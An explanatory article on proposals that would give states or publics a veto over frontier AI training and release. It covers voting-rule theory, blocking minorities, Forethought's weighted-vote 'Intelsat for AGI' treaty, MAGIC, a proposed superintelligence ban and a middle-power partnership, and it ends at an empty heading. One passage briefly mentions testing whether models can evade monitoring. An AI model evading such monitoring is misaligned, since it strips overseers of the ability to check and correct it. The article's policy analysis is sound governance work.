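# Proposals giving states or publics veto rights over frontier AI development

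## What a veto over AI development means

A veto over AI development is the power of one holder or a small group to stop others from building or releasing an AI system. Governments already have some of this power over companies on their own soil. Several proposals would extend it to foreign states or the public through a jointly run AI project, a treaty, locks on AI chips, a public vote or a company's charter. These proposals start from the fact that a few companies in two countries build the most capable systems. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models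 from the United States for 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

Frontier AI affects far more people than own it. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, describes governments that fear missing the benefits of advanced AI while still bearing the brunt of its harms. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power (a state with real resources, but far behind the two leaders) can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. The AI researcher Cotra goes further in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), arguing that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, partly because every military would come to depend on AI for protection against everyone else's. That is a forecast, and Cotra also notes that the top companies are currently within a few months of one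 another. Still, it explains the interest in consent. The leading party here means the state or company closest to building the most capable AI. Everyone else will live with what the leading party builds, and most have no means of building a rival.

### AGI, superintelligence and the size of a training run

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though proposals differ on exactly what qualifies. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal treats superintelligence as hypothetical but possibly three to five years away if performance keeps rising predictably with scale. Segal adds that other researchers are more sceptical.

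Neither word is much use as a trigger for a veto, since people can argue for years about whether a given system qualifies. Rule-writers therefore tend to use something they can count, such as the size of a training run. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP. (FLOPS, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip works.) The largest runs now take more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

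A rule can require approval for any training run above a set number of FLOP, and outsiders have some chance of checking compliance. Stanford HAI explains that analysts can estimate a run's FLOP from the hardware and how long it ran, even when the developer publishes nothing, though outsiders cannot fully confirm the estimates for recent American models. The other weakness is that FLOP measures the computation used in training rather than the model's ability. Better data and methods can make a smaller model more capable. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

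### Which decisions a veto can cover

A veto can apply as early as the start of a training run. If it holds, the model never exists, so nobody can steal it, leak it or use it in secret.

Deployment comes later, when a developer makes a finished model available to users. In June 2026, as Winter-Levy and colleagues recount, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after Anthropic had announced wider access to Mythos for institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions. The US government alone held this veto over deployment, and the fifteen countries had no vote. Because the veto came after training, the models still existed. A veto over public release also doesn't, by itself, restrict what a developer does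 with a model in-house.

Releasing a model's weights is a separate decision and deserves its own rule. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model on their own machines. With an API, users send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can stop answering. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, and unrestricted open weights were the next most common form of release. The June episode suggests that a government can shut off an API in an afternoon. It cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so a veto over weights must be used before release.

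The remaining decisions are whether to change the agreement's rules, for instance by raising the FLOP limit, and whether to punish someone who breaks them. A veto over punishment can undermine much of the rest of the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but cannot act against a violator. It reports to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each block a response.

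### Voting rules and blocking minorities

Under a simple majority rule, a proposal passes with more than half the votes. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as two thirds or three quarters. Under a unanimity (or consensus) rule, every member must agree, so each one holds a veto. Any of these thresholds can be combined with weighted voting, which gives members different numbers of votes, usually according to how much they pay in or how large they are.

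All of these voting rules are in common use. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that, among international organisations founded after the Second World War, about 45 percent use majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the survey a rough note, drawn partly from conversations with language models. The proportions are also a simplification, because many organisations use different rules for different decisions.

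A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal defeats a proposal. If n members have one vote each and a proposal needs k votes to pass, the blocking minority is n − k + 1 members, because their refusal leaves at most k − 1 votes in favor. With nine members and a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs six votes to pass, so 9 − 6 + 1 = 4 members can block it.

| Rule, nine members | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Chance of passing if each member independently has an 80% chance of voting yes |
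|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 5 | 98% |
| Two thirds | 6 | 4 | 91% |
| Three quarters | 7 | 3 | 74% |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 | 13% |

The last column is a simplified calculation that ignores how real states bargain and copy one another. It still shows how sharply the chance of passing can fall as the voting threshold approaches unanimity. A proposal that each member would probably support still fails about seven times in eight when all must agree.

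Under weighted voting, a member whose share of the votes is large enough has a veto. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), amendments need 85 percent of the votes, so any member with more than 15 percent can block one alone. The United States has about 17 percent, according to footnotes in *Lit review of some international organisations* (rosehadshar, 2026), a forum version of the Forethought survey. No other member has enough. The American veto follows from the country's vote share, whereas the Security Council's voting rule explicitly gives the permanent members theirs. Voting rules can also limit the power to block. The Council of the European Union normally needs 55 percent of its members, representing 65 percent of the population, to pass a measure, but it takes at least four members to block one, so the three largest countries cannot do so by themselves.

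These numbers can change a lot depending on whether the threshold counts all members or only those who vote, the central distinction in *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule 2005). If two of the nine members abstain and the rule requires two thirds of those voting, five of the remaining seven can pass a proposal and three can block it. If the rule requires two thirds of all members, the proposal still needs six votes, so two opponents can block it and abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

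### Speed against protection

Giving everyone a veto raises a design problem. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014) argue that it is hard to build a voting system that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. They find every major system unsatisfactory in some way.

Their reasoning, in the passages that rosehadshar quotes, begins with unanimity. If any member can refuse, a decision has to leave every member at least as well off as before, which makes joining safe. But unanimity also creates what they call decision costs. For example, a proposal might give eight members a gain of 10 units each and the ninth a loss of 5. It is plainly worth doing, but the ninth will refuse unless the others compensate it, and states find such payments difficult to arrange. Even a member that would gain from the proposal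 can refuse, hoping that the others will pay for its signature.

Majority voting removes both difficulties because the other members can outvote the objector, but it creates the opposite danger, that a majority will gain at the minority's expense. A proposal might give five of the nine members 1 unit each and take 3 from each of the other four. It would pass five to four, even though the group as a whole would lose 7 units. Posner and Sykes call this exploitation, and a two-thirds rule would prevent it in this case. Raising the threshold makes exploitation harder, since fewer members can be outvoted, but it also makes decisions slower and harder to reach, since more members must agree.

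The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had made a similar argument in 1962. As *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* presents it, the harm a decision does to unwilling members falls as more members must consent, reaching zero at unanimity, while the time and effort needed to reach a decision rise. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two. It is near unanimity when a bad decision could do grave harm and delay would do little, but lower when delay is itself dangerous. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, has several thresholds for similar reasons. Its Council decides procedural matters by simple majority, substantive matters by two thirds plus a majority in each of four groups of states, and the distribution of proceeds by unanimity.

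Some evidence suggests that vetoes make collective decisions harder. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations and found, according to Forethought's summary, that delegates rated problem-solving lower where consensus rules applied. The survey measured delegates' perceptions of their own organisations, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

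A right to leave can also protect a state, even without a veto. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states join organisations dominated by powerful ones when they get a free right to leave, especially where decisions do not need unanimity. Their statistical analysis of organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 supports this. This right offers less protection when harm crosses borders, because a state that leaves an AI agreement can still be harmed by the other members' systems.

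### What happens when nobody agrees

Whether blocking a proposal is cautious, an assumption made in the discussion so far, depends on the default, meaning what happens when the members reach no agreement.

In the earlier example of nine members and a two-thirds rule, the effect of a five-to-four vote depends on the default. If training runs above some size need approval, four members can stop a run that the other five want to allow. If runs are allowed unless the members vote to restrict them, the same four votes can block a restriction that five members want. A high threshold is thus poor protection for people already harmed by the status quo, because it makes the status quo harder to change.

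Goodin and List (2003) argue in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that an ordinary supermajority rule favours whichever option takes effect when nothing passes, even if that option has very little support. Sometimes people want this bias, as in a criminal trial, where the jury does not convict unless enough jurors vote to do so, but in other settings someone has to justify it.

Goodin and List consider a rule that treats both options alike by requiring the same supermajority for each. Under that rule, our nine members, split five to four, would have decided nothing. Goodin and List prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike, and reach a decision whenever one side has more votes. Simple majority gives minorities no veto, an ordinary supermajority rule favors one option, and the even-handed version sometimes produces no decision. For AI, the third choice looks unstable.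 A training run either starts or it does not, so if the members leave the matter open, whoever owns the chips will decide whether to start it.

Designers can, however, choose the default deliberately. At the World Trade Organization, members now automatically adopt the final ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the country that won, agree to reject it. A third possible default is that the old rules continue, which matters most when a technology has made the numbers in them outdated.

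### Promises, hold-up and entrenched rules

A commitment problem arises when a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. For example, a builder who has been paid in full in advance has little reason to come back and fix the roof. States often have this problem with one another because there is usually nobody to force them to keep their word. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model voting among countries that nobody can compel to obey the result. In the model, unanimity is the best rule across a wide range of conditions. The intuition is that a state seldom needs to be forced to do what it has just agreed to, while one that has lost a vote may refuse to comply. However, a veto does not remove the problem if states can ignore the veto too.

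Hold-up means withholding a needed consent in order to extract a concession. For example, the last homeowner on a street that a developer wants to rebuild may be willing to sell but ask for three times what the neighbours got. Unlike a sincere objector, who wants the project to stop, someone engaged in hold-up wants it to go ahead in exchange for a concession. The two can look identical to the other party, at least until somebody makes an offer.

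Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. A tennis club might set its fees by a show of hands but require three quarters of the members to approve selling the courts. The best-known example is the US Constitution. An amendment normally needs two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states, which is 38 of 50, so 13 states can block one. The difficulty of changing an entrenched rule can shift over time under the same text. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the same fractions have become harder to reach as the voting bodies have grown. The clause that entrenches a rule also needs protection. If an ordinary majority of the club can repeal the three-quarters requirement, that same majority can then sell the courts.

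## An international AGI project with weighted votes: "Intelsat for AGI"

Other states could gain a say over what the leading party builds by becoming part-owners of the project that builds it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes in detail an organisation that would develop AGI and later superintelligence. A group of governments led by the United States would own it, and each government's votes would depend on the size of its stake. The plan is named after Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build a global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with about 60 percent of Intelsat's votes but needed some allied support for important decisions.

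Forethought published the plan in January 2026 as work in progress, from a line of research it does not currently expect to continue, and warned that the specifics are almost certainly off. It gave exact figures so that critics would have something definite to argue with, and so that a worked-out version would exist if political opinion suddenly shifted. The figures also let readers calculate who could block which decisions.

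The plan counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system meets this definition.

### Members, outsiders and the ban on rival training

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chipmakers cannot currently replace.

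Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, matters at least as much to that supply, but Forethought leaves it off the list of founders to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still buy in later under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization. China could also buy in later, but it is not a founder because Forethought presumes that the US would refuse to have it as one. Any other country could join by investing and accepting the rules, and so could large companies.

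Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The appendix, a draft treaty in plain English, softens this ban. It lets a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The ban is meant to give the project a monopoly, at least for a while. A developer with no close rival can slow down without losing its lead, and Forethought thinks that even a few months' pause at the right moment could be hugely valuable.

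A country that stayed out would still have to follow the main rule to be "in good standing": it could train nothing above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission. It also could not attack members by cyber or other means. In return, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would also be able to buy the most advanced chips, which is not among the benefits for outsiders. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

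These terms are fairly generous for a country with no prospect of building frontier AI itself. They are much less attractive to China, which would have to give up its existing programme in return for a minority stake or none.

### Equity and votes

Members' votes would be proportional to their equity, meaning their share in the project's ownership and profits. The US would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be for all countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale in stages to new members. Companies and individuals could also buy some of this, but their shares would carry no votes.

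The reserved 10 percent would give each country little equity. If every country were in good standing, India, with nearly 18 percent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 percent of the equity, while the founders other than the US would hold 1.9 percent each on average. It is also unclear whether the reserved shares carry votes. The voting rule ties votes to equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a seat on the board of governors requires more than 1 percent of the investment.

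Most decisions need only a simple majority of the votes. The US would hold 52 percent of all equity, so it could win these votes alone.

Major decisions need the agreement of members holding two thirds of the votes and of two thirds of the founding members, with each founder counted equally. The main text gives three examples: what values and goals the developers should train into the AI, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights.

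### Who can block a major decision

The US can block any major decision by itself, because just over a third of the votes is enough to defeat a proposal under the weighted test and the US always has more than half.

Any four founders can also block one, since six of the nine must agree and each counts equally. The four chip-supply countries could do it together, and so could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally (the plan leaves the division open), four countries with a combined 7.5 percent of the equity could stop something that all the other owners wanted. A group of three or fewer allies has no veto.

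The added effect of the weighted test depends on how many countries outside the founding group hold voting shares. The percentages below are shares of the votes.

| Who holds voting shares | US | Other eight founders | Other countries | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 78% | 22% | 0% | Yes |
| Founders, plus the reserved 10% | 68% | 19% | 13% | Yes, narrowly |
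| Founders, the reserved 10% and half of the shares for sale | 59% | 17% | 24% | No |
| All equity | 52% | 15% | 33% | No |

In the top row, only the founders have votes, which would probably be the situation at the start. The US then has 52 of 67 points, or 78 percent, enough to pass the weighted test alone. It needs support from other founders only to pass the headcount test.

The US can pass the weighted test alone until voting shares total more than 78 points, because its 52 points are two thirds of 78. The total would exceed 78 only if countries outside the founding group held more than 11 points. Shares sold to companies don't count towards this total, since companies cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the US would still have at least 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 percent. Forethought admits companies to raise money and to make the plan more acceptable to the private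 sector, with the side effect that the shares they buy cannot dilute American control.

If all the equity ends up carrying votes, the nine founders together hold 67 percent, just over the two thirds required. If a founder with a stake of more than a third of a percent dissented, the others would need votes from outside the group. The outsiders, with 33 percent, could not quite block a proposal alone, but could do so with almost any founder's help.

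Requiring both US approval and a minimum number of members in favor makes agreement harder than an ordinary two-thirds rule among nine members. Suppose that only the founders have votes and that each independently has an 80 percent chance of voting yes. A proposal would have a 91 percent chance of passing under the ordinary rule, but only about 75 percent here, where it needs the US and at least five of the other eight. The US would no doubt pressure its allies, so the true figure could be quite different.

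### What happens when nobody agrees

Without approval to deploy a model or release its weights, the model stays inside the project. The allies can therefore block its release with their veto, although the project could presumably keep using it internally, for example to speed up its own research. If "deployment" does not cover such use, the US can authorise it by simple majority.

The draft treaty's longer list of major decisions includes the choice of which company will develop the AGI, so the project cannot begin until the US and at least five other founders, under the two-test rule, have agreed on a contractor. The list also includes excluding an applicant that is willing to pay and obey the rules, so such an applicant apparently gets in unless a supermajority votes to keep it out. With the headcount in force, four founders could block a US attempt to exclude China.

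Enforcing the agreement also requires a supermajority, so a member that breaks the rules goes unpunished unless enough votes favour a penalty. The US could block any penalty against itself, much as permanent members of the UN Security Council can. An ally that broke the rules could block a penalty with the votes of three friendly founders.

### Two gaps in the draft treaty text

The appendix is meant to spell out the proposal in more detail, but it leaves out the headcount requirement for founders. Under the draft, a major decision needs only two thirds of the votes. While only the founders had votes, the US would have enough to make every major decision alone. It could choose the contractor, release the model weights and amend the treaty, including the article on voting.

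This looks like an oversight, because the plan's stated aim is to put meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions, and without the headcount there would be no such limits at first. But an ally that signed the current draft would get a share of the profits and very little say. Anyone reviving the plan would need to write the headcount into the voting article and require the same double majority to amend it.

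The other gap is that the draft does not list the approval of training runs above 10^27 FLOP as a major decision, though it does list deployment, weight release and limits on the AI's "model spec", the document that describes how it should behave. Decisions that are not major need only a simple majority, so approval would seem to be up to the US. If an American company asked to train a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP outside the project, the US could approve the request by 52 to 48 even if every other voting member objected. The company would still have to accept oversight of whether the model could automate AI research, but judging the results might also need only a simple majority.

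The list may not be exhaustive, since the draft introduces it with the word "include". A related clause suggests that the allies get some influence over the project's own training. AI development must follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards a developer needs before moving on to more capable models, and members must adopt this policy by a supermajority of the votes. But this vote also has no headcount of founders, so the US could set the policy alone for as long as it held two thirds of the votes.

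The allies' veto is therefore strongest over what leaves the project and weakest over what anyone trains, even though a veto at the training stage could still prevent a dangerous model from existing.

### How the threshold compares with the models of 2026

The approval rule also applies to very few models, if any. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI training.

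Many leading models are trained with much less computation than that. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models set new performance records. In a forum post, backslashN writes that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the initial one, and calls this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computations (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

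"Most" allows for exceptions, and outside estimates of the size of Anthropic's biggest models differ. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, Nesov (2026) put the largest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly above the threshold. After the disclosure, in a reply to backslashN, Nesov used a much lower figure of 3 × 10^26 for the related model Fable 5, and guessed that a larger successor, due to start training in January 2027, would take around 1.5 × 10^27. These are informed guesses based on hardware and prices. If the lower figure is about right, one of the models the US government restricted in June 2026 would not have needed approval under the draft treaty.

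The draft allows the project to change the threshold as algorithms improve. Changing it is not on the list of major decisions either, so the US could raise it alone, and the other members could not lower it if the US objected.

A better measure than FLOP might help, but the obvious candidate, pretraining loss, has its own problems. It measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do,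 whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the work on new systems AI is doing. Such tests require judgement, and under the draft treaty a member with 52 percent of the votes would normally make the final decision when judgements differ.

### Why give the United States so much control?

Forethought defends the limited veto mostly on grounds of feasibility. The US already dominates AI, and without an international project it would most likely continue to do so, through either its companies or a government programme, so even a limited veto would be a gain for its allies. The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that other countries can get most of the benefit of an international project from real influence over a fairly small number of decisions, and that the US is more likely to agree if their influence is limited to those decisions.

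In return, other countries would share the cost with the US. If current trends continue, a single training run might cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Foreign researchers might also be more willing to take part. Countries that supply chips could guarantee deliveries, and they could also threaten to withhold them if the US went ahead alone.

Speed is another reason. An organisation that trains frontier models constantly has to make routine decisions about budgets, hiring, computing power and testing. If nine governments had to agree on each one, the project might fall behind its rivals. With 52 percent of the votes, the US can make these decisions alone. The drawback is that some decisions that look routine, such as approving training runs, may turn out to matter a great deal.

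The more ambitious aim is to reduce the risk of dictatorship. Forethought worries that whoever controls superintelligence could come to control the world, and argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to abuse such power than any one country. Each member would fear losing out to the others, so it would insist on checks and balances. One democracy might elect a leader with authoritarian ambitions, but most of them are much less likely to do so at the same time. Under the founders' headcount rule, a would-be American dictator would need the consent of five other governments to change what the AI is trained to value. The plan backs up this rule with kill switches in the data centres and model weights split among the founders.

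I find this the best argument for the plan, but it only works if the headcount is in the treaty.

 

The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Interim terms are quicker to agree on because governments can leave the hardest disputes for later. As Forethought's earlier study of Intelsat notes, a leading country may accept less influence later in exchange for more now, but it has less reason to do so if it expects its lead to grow. AGI could well widen the American lead. The draft also has no rule for what happens if the later talks fail, and if the interim terms continued, the US would have little reason to accept a smaller share.

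### Doubts and objections

Forethought calls the plan its tentative view of the best feasible option. Its main worries are that such a regime would be very unusual, that governments might run it badly, and that one central project could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. It has grown more hesitant since first writing the note. It now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up AI research less dramatically than it had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe, both of which would weaken the case for a monopoly.

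Some readers of the note replied that private development is hardly a safeguard against concentration, since one company could pull far ahead, and the heads of the leading companies may have more in common with one another than nine governments do. How persuasive this is depends on whether the governments can restrain the US, which again depends on the headcount.

The most obvious objection is that the plan excludes most of humanity. The founding countries have roughly 9 percent of the world's population. All other countries must obey the limit on training, but they have at most a third of the votes and no part in the headcount. Forethought concedes that this is unrepresentative and unjust, and defends it only as perhaps the best that the US would accept. One critic called the result a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes countries, mistakenly assuming that those five would hold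 67 percent of the votes. That is the share of all nine founders, and five founders are one short of passing the headcount. The complaint is fair about routine decisions, however, which a single country would control. Nick Bostrom's alternative of spreading ownership through shares in AI companies is partly an attempt to include more of the world.

Leaving China out of the founding group may be the more serious practical problem. The project's monopoly is supposed to give it time to be careful, but it would not have one if China kept training its own models. Some readers compared the plan with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed when the nuclear race was already under way. Cutting China off from AI-related trade might slow its programme, but it might also convince its government that it had to reach AGI first.

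The project could also speed up such a race. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is decisively ahead. Forethought accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, and considers this a good trade for the ability to stop and start. The value of that trade depends on whether the members would really stop, and under the plan's voting rules the United States would normally decide whether to pause the project's own training.

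## Other multinational projects: MAGIC and the middle-power Blueprint

Forethought's plan puts one country in charge of the joint project and keeps the founding group small. An earlier paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposes a project that would be open to every country but would ban more outside development. Its laboratory would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member countries would ban such work everywhere else, including at their own companies.

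### MAGIC: one laboratory and a worldwide moratorium

The ban would cover any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's threshold. Most of the leading models of 2026 would probably exceed that limit, even those trained unusually cheaply. Governments would order cloud companies to refuse larger runs and check one another's enforcement. They would also track advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

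The ban applies before training because Hausenloy and colleagues think testing a finished model is too late. Inside the laboratory, researchers would start at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to build something equally capable but provably safe. If they succeeded, they would move slowly on to more capable models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough, and until then nobody inside or outside the laboratory would build anything more powerful.

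The treaty could begin with the United States, China and a first group of supporters, as long as they promised early on that all other countries could join. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments, because giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing. If the laboratory later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the profits.

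Membership would not guarantee access to the research, however. The laboratory would be in a neutral place such as Singapore, use a network cut off from the internet, and admit only vetted scientists. It would screen its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that, for security, few people would take part in the most advanced work, although many countries would take part in the ban.

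It is much less clear who would control the laboratory. The abstract sets aside political feasibility and the detailed rules needed to enforce the ban, and the paper gives no voting rule for the laboratory. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also recommends MAGIC, promises democratic oversight and would let development go ahead once world leaders and AI experts judge it safe and beneficial. This leaves open which leaders would decide and how many would have to agree.

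### Filling in the missing voting rule

Suppose that 60 countries join MAGIC and each has one vote.

| Rule | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Could the US and China block a proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 60 | 1 | Yes, either one alone |
| Two thirds | 40 | 21 | Only with 19 other members |
| Simple majority | 31 | 30 | Only with 28 other members |

If decisions had to be unanimous, any member could stop the laboratory from building a more capable model and, because nobody else may build one, halt frontier AI progress everywhere. Some member would probably use this veto. If each of the 60 members independently had a 95 percent chance of voting yes, a proposal would pass about one time in twenty.

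The unanimity rule would also weaken the ban over time. As developers learn to get more out of each FLOP, they will eventually be able to train a dangerous model under the 10^24 limit. Hausenloy and colleagues propose to keep lowering the limit, but if that requires a unanimous vote, a single member with a promising AI industry could block it. So unanimity, while protecting well against the laboratory's own models, would give poor protection against models built elsewhere.

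With a simple majority, by contrast, 31 members could easily tighten the limit, but they could also approve a model that 29 others considered unsafe. A two-thirds threshold is a compromise on both counts. Different thresholds for different decisions might work better, such as three quarters of members to approve a more capable model but only a simple majority to lower the limit.

The United States and China would also be hard to persuade to accept equal votes, because they would have to shut down their leading companies' main work and then hold only 2 votes out of 60. States have given up vetoes before. According to Forethought, the technical unions of the nineteenth century were among the first international bodies to vote by majority, partly because their powers were narrow and their staff tended to be technical experts, who minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. MAGIC would also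 have many experts, but its powers would be far broader.

Secrecy complicates all three rules. A member with no scientists inside the laboratory would have to vote on the safety of a model it could not examine, relying on whatever the laboratory chose to release. To make an informed decision, it would need its own cleared inspectors or access to an independent safety report.

### From a joint laboratory to a ban

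Miotti, one of the three authors, now runs the campaign group ControlAI and argues for something simpler. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, calls for an outright international ban, starting with a domestic ban in the United States. A second essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, repeated the call in September 2026. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, an intermediate step toward this position, proposed measures to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, followed by international institutions to keep AI under control.

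The newer proposal has no joint laboratory, so world leaders would have no meeting at which to decide to build superintelligence. Each country would prevent the development of superintelligence at home, and the group would respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. The ban is also narrower than MAGIC's, which would have stopped ordinary frontier models too.

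Under this arrangement, a member state has no vote, only whatever pressure it can apply itself. As Miotti points out, the supply chain for advanced chips is very narrow. By blocking ASML's exports, the Netherlands could therefore do a good deal to stop a country that broke the ban. Most other countries could do little more than join the sanctions.

### The Blueprint: a project for the countries in between

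*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China build frontier AI together. Its 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, call these countries "bridge powers", meaning that they have substantial talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The proposal has no fixed list of members. Founders could participate fully, while other countries could join more loosely as research partners.

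Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, worsen the service or cut them off. If they avoid foreign models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 made the worry about being cut off look more reasonable.

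The partnership's main aim is guaranteed access to a good model that its members control. It would also try to build more reliable AI than the leading companies do, partly because hospitals, banks and governments might pay for it, and partly to attract researchers who dislike working for those companies. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to American companies long ago and might return, so fewer than 87 are available now.

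### Funding, decisions and American chips

Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their access to the resulting models could depend on how much they put in, an arrangement similar to that of CERN, the European physics laboratory. There is no overall budget, but Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the largest single training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion. The European Union has already committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including five "gigafactories" that should each have at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027.

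That could be enough to train a strong model. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that capacity, one gigafactory could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less compute than that.

Staying near the frontier is harder than reaching it once, because it takes constant experiments, many of which fail. In October 2025 data used by Abecassis and colleagues, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100 equivalents of AI computing power (the H100 is a common Nvidia chip), compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues concede that the partnership could not match American spending in the near term, and want it to bet on new methods instead.

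The Blueprint has no voting rule either, though it clearly doesn't favor unanimity. It blames slow consensus procedures for hampering some earlier joint projects, and proposes that member governments supervise an appointed leadership that can act on its own. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. A country's best chance to set limits would therefore come before it signed, when it could still refuse to join and take its chips and money elsewhere.

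One argument for the partnership is that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from others, which is an advantage for a country that fears dependency. But if the partnership builds a dangerous model, the same disagreements could make it difficult to hold the model back. To prevent this, the founding agreement could make non-release the default and require a supermajority to change it.

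A veto within the partnership would have no legal effect on an American or Chinese company. Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to influence the leaders indirectly. A country with its own model has less to lose if a foreign supplier cuts it off, so it can bargain harder over international rules. The partnership might also compete for scarce researchers by offering more responsible work, which could push companies to improve. Both effects are plausible, but they depend on the partnership having a model good enough to be a real alternative. The partnership would also be one more organisation building frontier AI, which MAGIC's treaty would forbid.

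The United States, on the other hand, would have direct influence over the partnership, because the plan assumes that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of them from American companies. If the US government refused to license those exports, the partnership could not grow until its members found other chips or learned to make their own.

### An assembly without a superpower veto

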